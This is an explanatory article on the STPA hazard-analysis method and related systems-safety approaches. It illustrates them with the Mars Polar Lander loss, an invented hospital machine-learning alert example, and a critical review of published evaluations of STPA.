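# STPA and System Dynamics in AI Safety Engineering

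## Why systems cause harm when no part has failed

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for working out how a system could cause harm, preferably before anyone builds it. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed it for aircraft, spacecraft and other systems that depend on software. It covers cases where a system causes harm even though all of its parts work as designed. System dynamics is an older technique for modelling how a system changes over time when its results feed back into its causes. Safety engineers now apply both to machine-learning models, the software agents built on them, and the companies that develop them.

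### The Mars Polar Lander

Leveson and Thomas (2018), in their STPA handbook, use the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander as an example of an accident without a component failure. The spacecraft reached Mars on 3 December 1999 and made no contact after its descent. It had to slow down using the atmosphere, then a parachute, then descent engines, which the flight software had to shut off at the moment of landing. The sensors that were there to detect touchdown also gave a brief false signal when the lander's legs unfolded, well before landing. Engineers expected this, but the software requirements did not mention it. The software treated the false signal as a landing and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

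The Jet Propulsion Laboratory review board's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) describes the mechanism in more detail. The software read each sensor 100 times a second and treated two touchdown readings in a row as a landing. It stored that result in a variable and did not reset it after the legs stopped shaking. At 40 metres, the software checked whether any sensor was stuck "on". None was by then, so the sensors passed the check, and the stored value triggered the engine shutdown. The lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second, against a planned 2.4. It sent no data during the descent, so the board could not confirm that this happened. The board called early shutdown the most probable cause but kept six other failure modes as plausible.

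Whether every part met its specification depends on which document it is judged against. The system requirements prohibited using the touchdown data until the lander was close to the ground, but this restriction was lost when engineers derived the software requirements. The software therefore met its own specification but violated the system requirements. A smaller discrepancy is that Leveson and Thomas attribute the early reading of the sensors to a decision by the software engineers, whereas the system requirements called for it, to keep the processor load constant. The handbook's description is fair for the sensors and engines, and fair for the software if judged by what its programmers were told to build.

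### The basic terms

STPA has its own vocabulary, which the lander can illustrate.

| Term | Meaning | In the lander |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | An outcome that the people with a stake in a system regard as unacceptable | The mission ends before it returns any science |
| Hazard | A system state that, together with worst-case surroundings, leads to a loss | The lander is moving too fast for its height above the ground |
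| Safety constraint | A condition that must hold to avoid a hazard | The lander's speed must stay low enough for its height |
| Controller | A person, team, organisation or program that issues commands to keep a process within limits | The flight software |
| Controlled process | What a controller acts on | The engines and, through them, the descent |
| Control action | A command that a controller gives to the process it controls | "Shut down the engines" |
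| Feedback | Information from the controlled process back to its controller | Readings from the leg sensors and the radar |
| Process model | What a controller believes about the state and behaviour of the process it controls | The stored value meaning "touchdown has occurred" |

For a program, "believes" is shorthand for the values it holds and the rules that interpret them.

A hazard is a state of the whole system. Beginners often confuse it with its possible causes, such as a false sensor signal. Leveson and Thomas advise against naming any component in a hazard, because doing so narrows the search for causes too early. They separate hazards from losses because a loss usually depends on things the designer cannot control. For example, the engineers of a nuclear plant can prevent a release of radioactive material, but they cannot control the wind direction, which affects whether a release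 harms people.

The safety of the shutdown command depended on the state of the descent. The software had to give the command within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over, but the same command at 40 metres destroyed the spacecraft. The software had access to the state of the descent only through its process model.

### Analysing a system part by part

Engineers have long had methods for anticipating accidents, and two of them are standard. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) goes through the components one at a time, asks how each could fail and traces the consequences upwards. Fault tree analysis starts from an unwanted event and works downwards, through "and" and "or" branches, to the combinations of failures that could bring it about. If two failures are independent, the chance of both is the product of their separate chances:

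P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

If two pumps fail independently, each on one flight in a thousand, both will fail on one flight in a million, which is why engineers install a second pump.

Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, counts fault trees among the tools whose assumptions about the causes of accidents "are no longer complete". Most safety engineering tools, she notes, are 50 to 70 years old. In the handbook, Leveson and Thomas list the conditions under which an analyst can take a system apart, study the pieces and add up the results:

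- Each component works independently of the others, and each event depends only on the events directly before and after it.
- A component behaves the same way on its own as it does within the whole.
- There are no feedback loops or other indirect interactions.
- The analyst can examine interactions two at a time and then combine them.

The weight of an object satisfies all four conditions, since one can weigh the pieces and add the results. The electromechanical systems of the mid-twentieth century came close enough to satisfying them for the methods to work well. Leveson and Thomas accept that the conditions still hold for some properties of modern systems, but argue that they rarely hold for safety in a system full of software. Different conditions fail in different examples they give.

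Even hardware failures are not always independent. The maker of an airliner's lithium-ion batteries calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The aircraft had a system for carrying smoke away from the cabin, but the battery malfunction also shut down the unit that powered it. Multiplying the probability of a battery fire by the probability of smoke removal failing would have given far too low a figure for both happening together, because the fire caused the failure. Fault trees can represent such a common cause, but only if the analyst already knows about it.

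Software raises a different difficulty because it does not wear out. Engineers can give pumps a failure rate because pumps wear out more or less at random, and engineers can count how often. If a program's instructions are wrong for some situation, they are wrong from the first day, and the result appears whenever that situation occurs. The handbook describes a Navy pilot who, as part of a planned test, tried to fire a dummy missile at the aircraft in front. The software was designed to substitute a better-placed missile if the chosen one had no clear shot. An antenna blocked the dummy, so the aircraft fired a live missile, and a test of the software against its specification would have found it working correctly.

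Checking the connections between components does not necessarily help. Leveson and Thomas give an example from Gregg Bartley and Barbara Lingberg, two engineers at the US Federal Aviation Administration. One program on an aircraft sends several others a true-or-false value for whether the flaps are extended. "True" might mean that the flaps have left the "up" position, that they have reached their first setting (which can take 5 to 10 seconds), or only that the pilot has moved the lever. If the flap engineers switch from one meaning to another, the document that defines the interface does not change, so the engineers responsible for the receiving programs have no reason to recheck them.

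People adjust what they do to what they perceive. At the University of Graz, the rudder pedals of a flight simulator kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in the real aircraft. The simulator left out the slight dip of the nose that a pilot feels as an aircraft comes to a stop, so pilots braked harder and for longer. Correcting the simulator's software to provide this feedback was a better remedy than the stronger pedals or pilot training that someone studying only the pedals or only the pilots would have chosen.

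Leveson and Thomas conclude from cases like these that analysis by decomposition "cannot identify these causes of accidents", a stronger claim than the record of the Mars Polar Lander supports. After NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999, JPL assembled a team of more than 50 senior experts to look for ways in which the lander might fail too. JPL reports that the team's fault tree for the landing included a premature touchdown signal, so the team had used decomposition to identify the right event before the landing. The team was satisfied after the contractor, Lockheed Martin, described how it had designed and tested the software. The review board advised projects to use system-level fault trees or something similar, and to do so earlier.

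The fault tree lacked a way to test the reassurance. It included "engines shut down too early", but it did not prompt anyone to ask what the software would need to know to shut them down at the right time, where that information would come from, and what else could produce the same reading. Those questions lead to the lander's legs, which could produce that reading. A careful engineer could have asked them while using a fault tree, so the lander is better evidence for asking them routinely than for abandoning the tree.

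### STAMP: safety as a matter of control

Leveson's alternative is an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* presented it as based on systems theory, and her 2012 book *Engineering a Safer World* develops it at length. In STAMP, an accident happens because the system failed to enforce a safety constraint. A broken component can cause this, but so can a missing requirement, a delayed reading or two controllers that give conflicting commands.

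STPA treats safety as an emergent property, which arises from how the parts of a system interact and which no part has by itself. Leveson and Thomas illustrate this with air traffic. If every airline chose its own times and routes, a great many flights might try to land at Heathrow at five in the afternoon. The airspace would then be dangerous even if every aircraft worked perfectly and every schedule made sense for its airline. Air traffic control exists to enforce a minimum distance between aircraft, which the airlines would not maintain on their own.

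Control here includes physical devices such as interlocks, which block a dangerous combination of settings, as well as maintenance procedures, regulation, insurance and workplace culture. Controllers form a hierarchy that Leveson calls the control structure, with commands running down and feedback running up. For example, an airline controls the pilot, who controls the autopilot.

The same vocabulary can describe the people who built the lander. A test in June 1997 had shown the false signal from the legs. Two weeks later the programmers reviewed the touchdown code without taking the signal into account, and the engineer responsible for the sensors was not at the review. A test of the whole spacecraft in June 1998 might have exposed the fault, but technicians had wired the sensors wrongly because of a mistake in a drawing. They corrected the wiring but did not repeat the leg-deployment test.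 Like its software, the organisation had a false picture of the legs because the information that would have corrected it did not arrive or did not register. An analysis confined to hardware and code would have missed these organisational causes.

Counting law, culture and self-interest as control also calls for caution, because we can then describe almost any accident afterwards as a lapse of control. Being able to do so is no evidence that the model is right. Leveson and Thomas say that STAMP leaves out no causes and includes the older chain-of-failures model as a special case. That claim describes the model's scope, but whether the model helps engineers find dangers they would otherwise miss depends on the methods built on it. Engineers use STPA, which has four steps, before an accident. CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) is the related method for investigating an accident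 that has already happened.

Leveson and Thomas consider systems theory, as they use it, suited to systems that people design, where the basic plan is known and changes are controlled. They consider it less suited to the weather or to communities, whose behaviour nobody designed. Much of what matters about AI in use involves both kinds of system, because a designed product operates among people who respond to it in their own ways.

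Three other methods address problems that STPA handles less well. Problem frames, which the software engineer Michael Jackson devised, separate what a program does from the effects it is meant to have in the world, and make explicit the assumptions that connect the two. System dynamics models how quantities build up and drain away over time as effects feed back into their causes. Community-based system dynamics involves the people who live with a problem in modeling its causes.

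### An invented example

One invented case will serve to compare the methods. The hospital, the model and the figures are all fictitious.

A hospital uses a machine-learning model to score each patient's risk of deteriorating. When the predicted risk is 0.20 or more, the system alerts the ward team. The hospital retrains the model every quarter on its recorded outcomes. In one group of patients, 40% deteriorate if untreated and 10% if treated early.

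## How an STPA is carried out

Leveson and Thomas divide an STPA into four steps. Analysts first define the losses, hazards and safety constraints, then model the control structure, identify unsafe control actions in it, and work out the loss scenarios that explain those actions. Each step uses the results of the one before, and analysts revise earlier results as they learn more. Older teaching material numbers the steps differently. In 2016 lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, "Step 1" means finding unsafe control actions, because the numbering starts after the losses and the control structure.

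Leveson and Thomas recommend starting an STPA before there is a detailed design, so that the results can shape it. They cite a 1984 estimate that engineers make 70 to 90% of safety-related design decisions during the concept stage. The hospital in the invented example already uses its alert, so its analysts would follow the same steps to look for gaps in an existing design.

### Step 1: losses, hazards and constraints

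The analysts begin by asking the people with a stake in the system what they value, and turn each answer into a loss. Death and injury are the usual ones, but a failed mission, a leak of sensitive information or a damaged reputation also qualifies if the stakeholders find it unacceptable. A loss should not name a cause such as "human error" or "brake failure". If the stakeholders decide to leave some loss out of the analysis, the analysts should record that decision. One loss is enough for the hospital:

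- L-1: A patient dies or suffers serious harm.

The analysts then decide where the system ends and its surroundings begin. The most useful boundary encloses whatever the designers have some control over. For an aircraft, damage from bad weather is a hazard, but the weather itself is not, because it lies outside the boundary. A hazard must also be a state that the designers never want. "Aircraft in flight" is therefore not a hazard, even though it can precede a crash, because an aircraft has to fly.

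- H-1: A patient at high risk goes without early treatment [L-1].
- H-2: A patient receives treatment that he or she does not need [L-1].

The brackets link each hazard to the loss it can lead to. "High risk" here means a chance of at least 0.20 of deteriorating without early treatment. If H-1 instead referred to patients whom the model scores at 0.20 or more, a patient wrongly scored at 0.10 would fall outside the hazard, and the analysts might never look for that error. Beginners also tend to put the word "unsafe" in the hazard, which makes the definition circular, or to write a long list of hazards. Leveson and Thomas suggest grouping them if there are more than about seven to ten.

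Reversing a hazard gives a safety constraint. A second kind of constraint covers what must happen if the hazard occurs anyway.

- SC-1: A patient at high risk must receive early treatment [H-1].
- SC-2: If a patient at high risk goes without early treatment, staff must detect any deterioration in time to limit the harm [H-1].

Neither constraint mentions an alert or a model, because prescribing a solution this early could lead analysts to overlook a better one, such as more frequent rounds by nurses.

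In a large STPA, analysts may split a hazard into smaller ones by asking what must be controlled to prevent it. For example, an aircraft may come too close to objects on the ground because it slows down too little, accelerates too much or steers the wrong way, and each of these leads to its own constraint.

### Step 2: the control structure

In the second step, the analysts draw a diagram of the control structure. They start with a coarse version, in which "flight crew" might stand for two or three pilots, and add detail later. They can begin the next step with just one controller, one control action and one controlled process.

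When the control structure is not obvious, the analysts can use the safety constraints to help build it. They give each controller responsibilities that together would enforce the constraints. For each responsibility, they identify the information the controller needs, which belongs in its process model, and then the feedback that could provide it. For example, an aircraft's brake control unit may be responsible for pulsing the brakes in a skid. It therefore needs information about whether the aircraft is skidding, which wheel speed readings can provide. Drawing the diagram sometimes reveals a controller that has no feedback on the thing it controls, or two controllers that can give the same component conflicting commands.

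The hospital's structure has three controllers. A data team prepares the retrained model each quarter. "Approve retraining" means the safety committee allows the hospital to put that model into use.

| Controller | Controls | Control actions | Feedback | Process model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety committee | Alert software | Approve retraining; reject retraining | Quarterly report comparing the retrained model's predictions with recorded outcomes | Whether the retrained model estimates risk correctly |
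| Alert software | Ward team | Send alert | Patients' test results and vital signs; the team's acknowledgement of alerts | Each patient's risk; whether the team has responded |
| Ward team | Patients' care | Start early treatment | Direct observation of the patient | How ill the patient is |

Control involves pursuing a goal and usually some authority. Triggering a response is not enough: a high temperature reading can cause a controller to switch on a fan, but the reading is still feedback. Leveson and Thomas discuss TCAS, an aircraft system that warns pilots of possible collisions and tells them how to avoid them. Pilots must follow its instructions, so in some respects TCAS controls the pilots. Suppose that the hospital's rules likewise require the ward team to assess any patient for whom the software sends an alert. The software then controls the team in this respect. If the rules left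 the assessment to the team's discretion, the alert would be better drawn as information. Mistakes of this kind usually have little effect on the analysis, since the analysts also examine missing and delayed information in the fourth step.

An arrow in the diagram means only that there is a way to send the command or feedback. A nurse, for example, may ignore an alert, sometimes for good reason, and later steps deal with that possibility. The diagram also leaves out purely physical relationships, such as which components are close enough for a fire to spread between them. A common mistake is to use labels such as "command" or "status", which give the analysts nothing specific to examine.

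### Step 3: unsafe control actions

The analysts now take each control action in the diagram and ask in what circumstances it could lead to a hazard. There are four ways in which this can happen:

- The controller does not provide the action.
- The controller provides the action.
- The controller provides it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The controller stops it too soon or applies it for too long.

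The last of the four categories applies only to actions that have a duration, such as holding the brakes on. An action with the wrong strength or direction counts as "provided". Leveson and Thomas describe the four categories as "provably complete", but they do not give a proof alongside the claim.

A well-formed UCA has five parts. In the handbook's example, an aircraft's automatic braking system (the source) provides (the type) the brake command (the control action) during a normal take-off (the context), and a bracketed reference identifies the hazard. The context is essential because engineers would not include a command that was always unsafe.

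Analysts commonly make two mistakes when writing the context of a UCA. One is to state the result instead, as in "provides the brake command resulting in a collision", which leaves out the circumstances that the designers have to guard against. The other is to state the controller's belief, as in "when it incorrectly believes the aircraft is landing". The context should describe the actual conditions. A false belief is one possible cause of the UCA, and analysts look for causes in the fourth step.

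| | Send alert | Approve retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | UCA-1: The alert software does not send an alert when an untreated patient is at high risk [H-1] | UCA-4: The safety committee does not approve retraining when the current model scores high-risk patients below the alert threshold and the retrained model would not [H-1] |
| Provided | UCA-2: The alert software sends an alert when the patient is at low risk [H-2] | UCA-5: The safety committee approves retraining when the retrained model scores high-risk patients below the alert threshold [H-1] |
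| Too early, too late or out of order | UCA-3: The alert software sends an alert too late for early treatment when a patient is at high risk [H-1] | UCA-6: The safety committee approves retraining too early, when the quarter's outcome records are still incomplete [H-1, H-2] |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Not applicable: an alert is a single message | Not applicable: an approval is a single decision |

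The committee must make opposite decisions to avoid UCA-4 and UCA-5, so it cannot make the system safe by refusing every retrained model. It needs a way to tell which situation it is in.

Analysts keep a UCA in the table even if a safeguard elsewhere in the system might prevent the harm. A nurse might notice a deteriorating patient without an alert, but UCA-1 stays because STPA is a worst-case analysis and the nurse may be busy. If the analysts find an important UCA that no hazard covers, their list of hazards is probably incomplete. For instance, they might realise that visitors can read the alerts on a corridor screen. They would then have to decide whether to count a breach of privacy as a loss.

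Each UCA can be reversed to give a constraint on one controller. For UCA-5 it reads:

- C-5: The safety committee must not approve retraining when the retrained model scores high-risk patients below the alert threshold [UCA-5].

This says what the committee must avoid, but not how it could tell that the situation has arisen.

Not every combination leads to a hazard. Baumgart and Punnekkat, in *1.2 Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, apply STPA to a quarry where a central system directs a fleet of driverless vehicles and an operator can take over a single vehicle by remote control. A late request for control would at worst frustrate the operator, but if the central system unintentionally releases a vehicle, the vehicle may be moving with no controller connected. A simplified version of this one situation produced 15 UCAs.

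Based on the same case, Baumgart and Punnekkat criticize STPA for having analysts take one control action at a time. Analysts may then miss a danger that arises from a combination, such as two systems that each register the other as in charge of the vehicle. They propose adding a formal model of the systems' states, for example a Petri net, which represents states and the events that move a system between them. The handbook does allow the context of a UCA to include earlier actions and the states of other controllers, so an analyst who thinks of such a combination can record it. But an analyst can also fill in the table without looking for one.

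### Step 4: loss scenarios

A loss scenario explains why a controller would give an unsafe control action, or why a sound control action would not have its intended effect. The analysts add sensors and actuators (the devices that carry out commands) to the control structure, then work backwards from an unsafe control action to its causes. The table lists the main classes of scenario, with examples from the handbook's aircraft brakes and invented examples from the hospital.

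| Class of scenario | Aircraft brakes | Hospital alert |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty control algorithm: the controller's rule for choosing actions is wrong or out of date | The crew leave a faulty brake unit switched on because their procedures do not tell them to switch it off | The software sends no second alert within 12 hours, even if the patient gets worse |
| Wrong process model: the controller misreads or ignores correct feedback | The brake unit treats a momentary wheel speed of zero as a stopped aircraft | The software reads a potassium level in the wrong units |
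| Missing, delayed or misleading feedback | No touchdown signal arrives because the wheels are sliding on a wet runway | Test results reach the software six hours late |
| Action not carried out, or carried out badly | The brake command arrives but the hydraulic pressure is too low | The alert goes to the phone of a nurse who has gone home |

A controller may also fail physically, or receive an unsafe command from another controller. Feedback problems often cause a wrong process model, so one scenario can involve more than one row. To cover security as well as safety, the analysts ask how an attacker could cause each problem, for example by blocking the wheel-speed signal.

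According to Leveson and Thomas, the most common mistake is to list only single factors, such as "sensor failure" or "loss of power". The analyst then misses how several factors combine, and the work turns into a form of FMEA. The quarry example comes close to this mistake because Baumgart and Punnekkat attribute the unintended release of a vehicle to a software fault or a transmission error and go no further, although theirs is a short demonstration. The handbook traces its touchdown scenario further back, to causes that a designer can act on. The signal might be missing because the wheels are sliding on water, because the software delays the wheel-speed readings by filtering them, or because a crosswind landing produces conflicting signals.

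For the hospital, the analysts might start from UCA-5 and ask why a careful committee would approve a model that misses high-risk patients. The committee relies on a report that compares predictions with outcomes, so the analysts would ask how that report could look reassuring when the model is wrong.

- LS-1, for UCA-5: Earlier alerts have led the ward team to treat most patients in one high-risk group early. As a result, few of them deteriorate, and the hospital's records show this. Retraining on those records produces a model that scores the group below the alert threshold. The committee's report compares the model's predictions with the same kind of records, and they agree. The committee believes that the model estimates risk correctly and approves it [UCA-5]. The software then sends no alerts for the group [UCA-1], and patients at high risk go without early treatment [H-1].

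The group's rates of deterioration, 40% without early treatment and 10% with it, show how easily this could happen. If a share *f* of the group receives early treatment, the proportion that the hospital records as deteriorating is:

0.40 × (1 − *f*) + 0.10 × *f* = 0.40 − 0.30*f*

The recorded rate falls below 0.20 once *f* exceeds two-thirds. A model that does not account for treatment and learns the recorded rate will then score the group below the threshold. If everyone were treated, the predicted and recorded rates would both be 10%, but the risk without treatment would still be 40%.

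The records are correct, but they reflect both the patients' risk and the effect of treating them, and the committee reads them as a measure of risk alone. Leveson and Thomas include a similar case among their causes of inadequate feedback. When an aircraft's wheels lock, the sensors correctly report a wheel speed of zero while the aircraft is still moving.

In STPA, analysts ask whether the feedback matches the true state, but they need to know something about medicine and data to answer. Someone without that knowledge might write only "the report contains an error", so the handbook advises bringing experts on the system's design and operation into this step.

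### From loss to requirement

The scenario shows what the committee lacks, and a requirement follows from it:

- R-1: Before approving retraining, the safety committee must receive an estimate of each patient group's risk without early treatment, and must reject a model that scores a high-risk group below the alert threshold [C-5, LS-1].

To meet R-1, the hospital would have to record who received early treatment and when. It would also need a sound estimate of what would have happened without that treatment, which is hard to get when nearly everyone in the group has had it. The few untreated patients may differ from the others, perhaps because staff judged them to be less ill. STPA can show that the committee needs this estimate, but the hospital would need statistical methods to produce it.

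Each result carries a link to the one it came from, so anyone can follow the reasoning in either direction.

| Result | Content | Comes from |
|---|---|---|
| L-1 | A patient dies or suffers serious harm | Stakeholders |
| H-1 | A patient at high risk goes without early treatment | L-1 |
| SC-1 | A patient at high risk must receive early treatment | H-1 |
| UCA-5 | The committee approves a model that scores high-risk patients below the threshold | H-1 |
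| C-5 | The committee must not do so | UCA-5 |
| LS-1 | The outcome records reflect treatment as well as underlying risk | UCA-5 |
| R-1 | The committee must receive estimates of risk without early treatment, and act on them | C-5, LS-1 |

Suppose a manager proposes two years later that nurses stop recording when treatment began, to save time. A reviewer can follow the links to see what the proposal alone doesn't reveal, that R-1 depends on those times and exists to prevent L-1. The hospital can also use the links to design tests. For R-1, it could give the committee a deliberately flawed model and see whether the report exposes the flaw.

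### Thomas's formal scenarios

The table of UCAs gives an analyst a fixed set of cells to fill. For the fourth step, the handbook lists possible causes but gives less guidance on how to search them or when to stop. John Thomas, the handbook's co-author, had earlier observed in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (2012) that nobody had yet defined a formal structure for STPA and that people applied it ad hoc. His *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (2025) presents a more formal way to carry out the fourth step.

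The analysts start with a few broad scenarios, look for solutions to them, and only then refine both in more detail. The broad scenarios fall into four classes, according to where things first go wrong:

- Class 1, the controller: its input correctly shows the true situation, but it gives the unsafe control action anyway.
- Class 2, the feedback: the controller's input is itself wrong, late or missing.
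- Class 3, the path from controller to process: the controller gives a sound command, but the process does not receive it properly.
- Class 4, the process: it receives a sound command but does not respond properly.

Each class has a sentence template, as UCAs do. The Class 1 template fixes both the controller's input and its output, so the only question left for the analysts is why the controller would make that decision.

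Thomas fills in the Class 1 template for the Mars Polar Lander. In his scenario, the thruster controller gives the shutdown command while the lander is in the air, even though the touchdown input correctly shows that it has not landed. This seemingly unlikely behavior fits the review board's most probable explanation, in which the software acted on a stored value after the sensors had returned to normal. Writing the scenario down suggests blocking the shutdown unless the sensors indicate a landing at that moment. The false signal that created the stored value belongs in Class 2, so analysts would need both classes to describe the whole accident. Thomas knew the cause when he chose the example, so it illustrates the technique but does not test it.

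If a broad scenario needs more detail, the analysts can ask people who know the system. On one real project this took less than 15 minutes. For a more thorough search, Thomas provides a general model of a controller for the analysts to go through part by part: its responsibilities, decision rule, process model and operating mode, how it interprets its inputs, and any other inputs that might conflict. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, also applies the four UCA types to the process model. The controller may fail to update it, update it wrongly, update it too early or too late, or stop updating it too soon.

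In the hospital example, LS-1 belongs in Class 2 because the report misled the committee. The Class 1 template would prompt the analysts to consider a committee that approves the retrained model even though the report correctly shows that it misses high-risk patients. The members might look only at the model's average accuracy, which may have improved, or they might assume that they can delay a model but not refuse it. R-1 already requires the committee to reject such a model, but the analysts might now add that the report must show results for each group and that the hospital must keep the old model available. Analysts who stopped at the flaw in the data could easily miss these points.

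Thomas lists drawbacks as well as benefits. The formal approach has more rules and takes longer to teach, and he considers it unclear whether it takes longer to carry out. He also says it has revealed overlooked scenarios in every project so far, though he is reporting on a method he developed.

### CAST: investigating an accident

Thomas (2020) describes CAST as a method for finding the inadequate control that caused a past accident. *What do applications of system thinking analysis methods tell us about accident causation* (2019) lists STAMP and CAST together as one of four widely used approaches to analysing accidents as system problems, alongside AcciMap, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, and the Functional Resonance Analysis Method.

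An investigator who uses CAST already knows the loss and has to explain why the control structure did not prevent it. The 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, shows what such an analysis can reveal, although Leveson and Thomas discuss it for another purpose. Three controllers could influence how the pilots responded to a collision warning: TCAS on board, the air traffic controller on the ground, and the airline, which trained the pilots. The designers of TCAS expected pilots to follow its advice if it conflicted with the ground controller's. They also assumed that airlines would teach this and that two ground controllers would be on duty.

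For some time, the Swiss control centre had operated without two controllers on duty at night. The airline had long failed to train its pilots to follow TCAS in a conflict, and apparently either nobody was responsible for checking this or whoever was responsible did not check. Maintenance work had also disabled the control centre's audible conflict alarm without the controller's knowledge. An investigation that stopped at the last decision in the cockpit or the control room would have left all these weaknesses in place.

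If a patient in the hospital deteriorated without an alert, investigators would likewise ask what the report the safety committee received showed on the day it approved the model, and why approval seemed reasonable at the time. If LS-1 explained the approval, replacing the committee's members would not prevent another such failure, because their successors would receive the same report.

### Organisations and leading indicators

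Leveson and Thomas also use STPA to redesign organisations. The organisation usually exists already, so the analysts begin with interviews to find out what is going wrong and what people think the causes are. They use the answers to draw up principles for the culture the organisation needs, and then specific requirements. They model the control structure, adding each manager's responsibility, authority and accountability, and check who, if anyone, is carrying out each requirement.

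The handbook's example is a company that struggles to deliver its products on time and within budget. Staff report that project managers skip formal reviews to stay on schedule. One resulting requirement is that someone other than the project manager must decide whether a project has passed a review. The control structure also shows that four managers at the same level are all assumed to coordinate projects, but nobody has been given the job. The example is generic because the results from real companies are confidential, so it cannot show how well the approach works in practice.

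Products and organisations can become less safe after the analysis is finished. Leveson and Thomas therefore use STPA to find leading indicators, which are signs that risk is rising before an accident happens. Their handbook derives these indicators from the assumptions behind a particular design, whereas many companies look for general signs such as a maintenance backlog. The idea is adapted from planning methods that the RAND Corporation developed for the US Army in the late 1980s.

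In one of its cases, a chemical company judged a catalyst to be inert in the 1970s. The catalyst's composition and manufacture changed over the years, and two of the company's plants had explosions related to it. Engineers still assumed the catalyst was inert when they designed a new plant, which later had a serious accident involving it. If the company had recorded the assumption and assigned someone to check it, the first explosion should have prompted a review.

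There are several ways to protect an assumption. A shaping action, such as a physical interlock, is built into the design to keep the assumption true. A hedging action, such as an emergency shutdown system, prepares for its failure. A signpost is a future event that should prompt someone to check the assumption. For example, the designers of TCAS assumed that there would be no more than 24 aircraft within five nautical miles, so a change that allowed aircraft to fly closer together would require a review of the design. For each indicator, the organisation should record the assumption, how and when to check it, and what to do if it no longer holds.

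The hospital's R-1 rests on the assumption that staff record early treatment accurately. The hospital could compare a sample of patients' notes with the database every quarter, and treat any change of record system as a signpost for an extra check. If too many treatments were missing, it would suspend retraining until staff had corrected the records. Leveson and Thomas advise deciding on such a response in advance, because people tend to explain away a warning that conflicts with their other goals. They also suggest that someone outside the project may need to be responsible for monitoring, which for the hospital would mean someone outside the team that maintains the model.

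## How well STPA works and what it costs

Leveson and Thomas claim that in all of the many evaluations comparing STPA with fault trees, FMEA and other older methods, STPA found every causal scenario the older methods found. By their account, it also found many more, often ones that involved software or in which no part had failed, and it took much less time and money. In some cases, they say, the system had already had an accident that the analysts didn't know about, and only STPA found the cause.

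Leveson and Thomas are not neutral judges, since Leveson developed STPA and Thomas lists himself as its co-developer in *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (2026). Their handbook is a practical guide without references, and for these evaluations they only direct readers to talks at MIT's own workshops.

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) describes a comparison that Leveson, Thomas and three colleagues wrote up in 2014. Leveson's group used an aircraft's wheel brakes to compare STPA with ARP 4761, a recommended safety assessment process for civil aircraft that includes fault trees and FMEA. They concluded that STPA identified hazards that ARP 4761 omitted, particularly those involving software, human factors and operations. Thomas also wrote a 2024 evaluation of STPA for aviation safety. People who have spent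 years working on a method will probably apply it more skilfully than its rivals, so comparisons by outsiders are stronger evidence.

### A controlled experiment

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, of the University of Stuttgart, knew of no controlled experiment comparing STPA with fault trees or FMEA, so they ran one with 21 students. They had some stake in the result because they also built software to support STPA, but they were not part of the MIT group.

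The students had little experience of safety analysis. They formed three teams of seven, and every team used all three methods, each on a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes, and the aircraft collision warning system TCAS. After two hours of training in a method, a team had two hours to apply it and agree on a list of software safety requirements. The experiment produced nine lists, three for each method.

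| Average result | Fault trees | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all requirements reported ("recall") | 0.231 | 0.326 | 0.443 |
| Share of all types of requirement ("coverage") | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Time | 88 minutes | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |

The differences in effectiveness were statistically significant, and so was the extra time STPA took. The students rated the three methods as about equally easy to use and understand. STPA took 23% longer than FMEA but produced about 36% more requirements, so it took slightly less time per requirement. The STPA teams also came close to the two-hour limit and might have found more with more time.

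These results support the claim that STPA finds more than the older methods, at least when beginners use it on small systems. They do not support the claim that it finds everything the older methods find. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner calculated recall as follows:

recall of a method = requirements reported with that method ÷ total requirements reported with all three

The three recall figures add up to exactly 1, so either the total included repeats or no two methods found the same requirement. Suppose FMEA finds 10 requirements and STPA finds the same 10 plus another 5. If the total counts each requirement once, it is 15, and the recall figures are 0.67 and 1, which add up to 1.67. If the total counts every entry on both lists, it is 25, and the figures are 0.4 and 0.6, which add up to 1. The three actual figures don't show how much the methods' findings overlap if their total included repeats,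 and if it didn't, STPA missed everything that the other methods found.

The coverage figures are more informative. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner sorted the requirements into types, such as those for a missing input or a wrong output, and counted how many types each method addressed. On average, an STPA team missed three in ten of the types that the teams together addressed.

### What a longer list shows

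Ideally, we would judge a hazard analysis method by the proportion of a system's real dangers it finds and the proportion of its findings that are real dangers. The Stuttgart experiment measured neither, because there was no list of real dangers to compare with the students' requirements. Some of the extra requirements may have been trivial or wrong. In the hospital example, an analysis could list thirty ways for an alert to arrive late and still omit LS-1, the scenario in which successful treatment hides a group's risk from the retrained model.

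Nobody has a complete list of dangers for a real system, so the cases in which analysts did not know about an accident are potentially the best evidence in the handbook. In those cases, the organisers knew of at least one real danger and could check whether each method found it. But Leveson and Thomas do not say how many such cases there were, who the analysts were, or how close a scenario had to come to the accident to count as finding its cause.

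The experiment also cannot show how much the results depend on the analysts, because only one team applied STPA to each system. Results from seven students working for two hours may be a poor guide to what professionals achieve over weeks or months.

### STPA at Google

Google has published more than most companies about using STPA. Its site reliability engineers, who keep its online services running, use the method to look for causes of outages. *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) dates the company's first use of the method to 2020.

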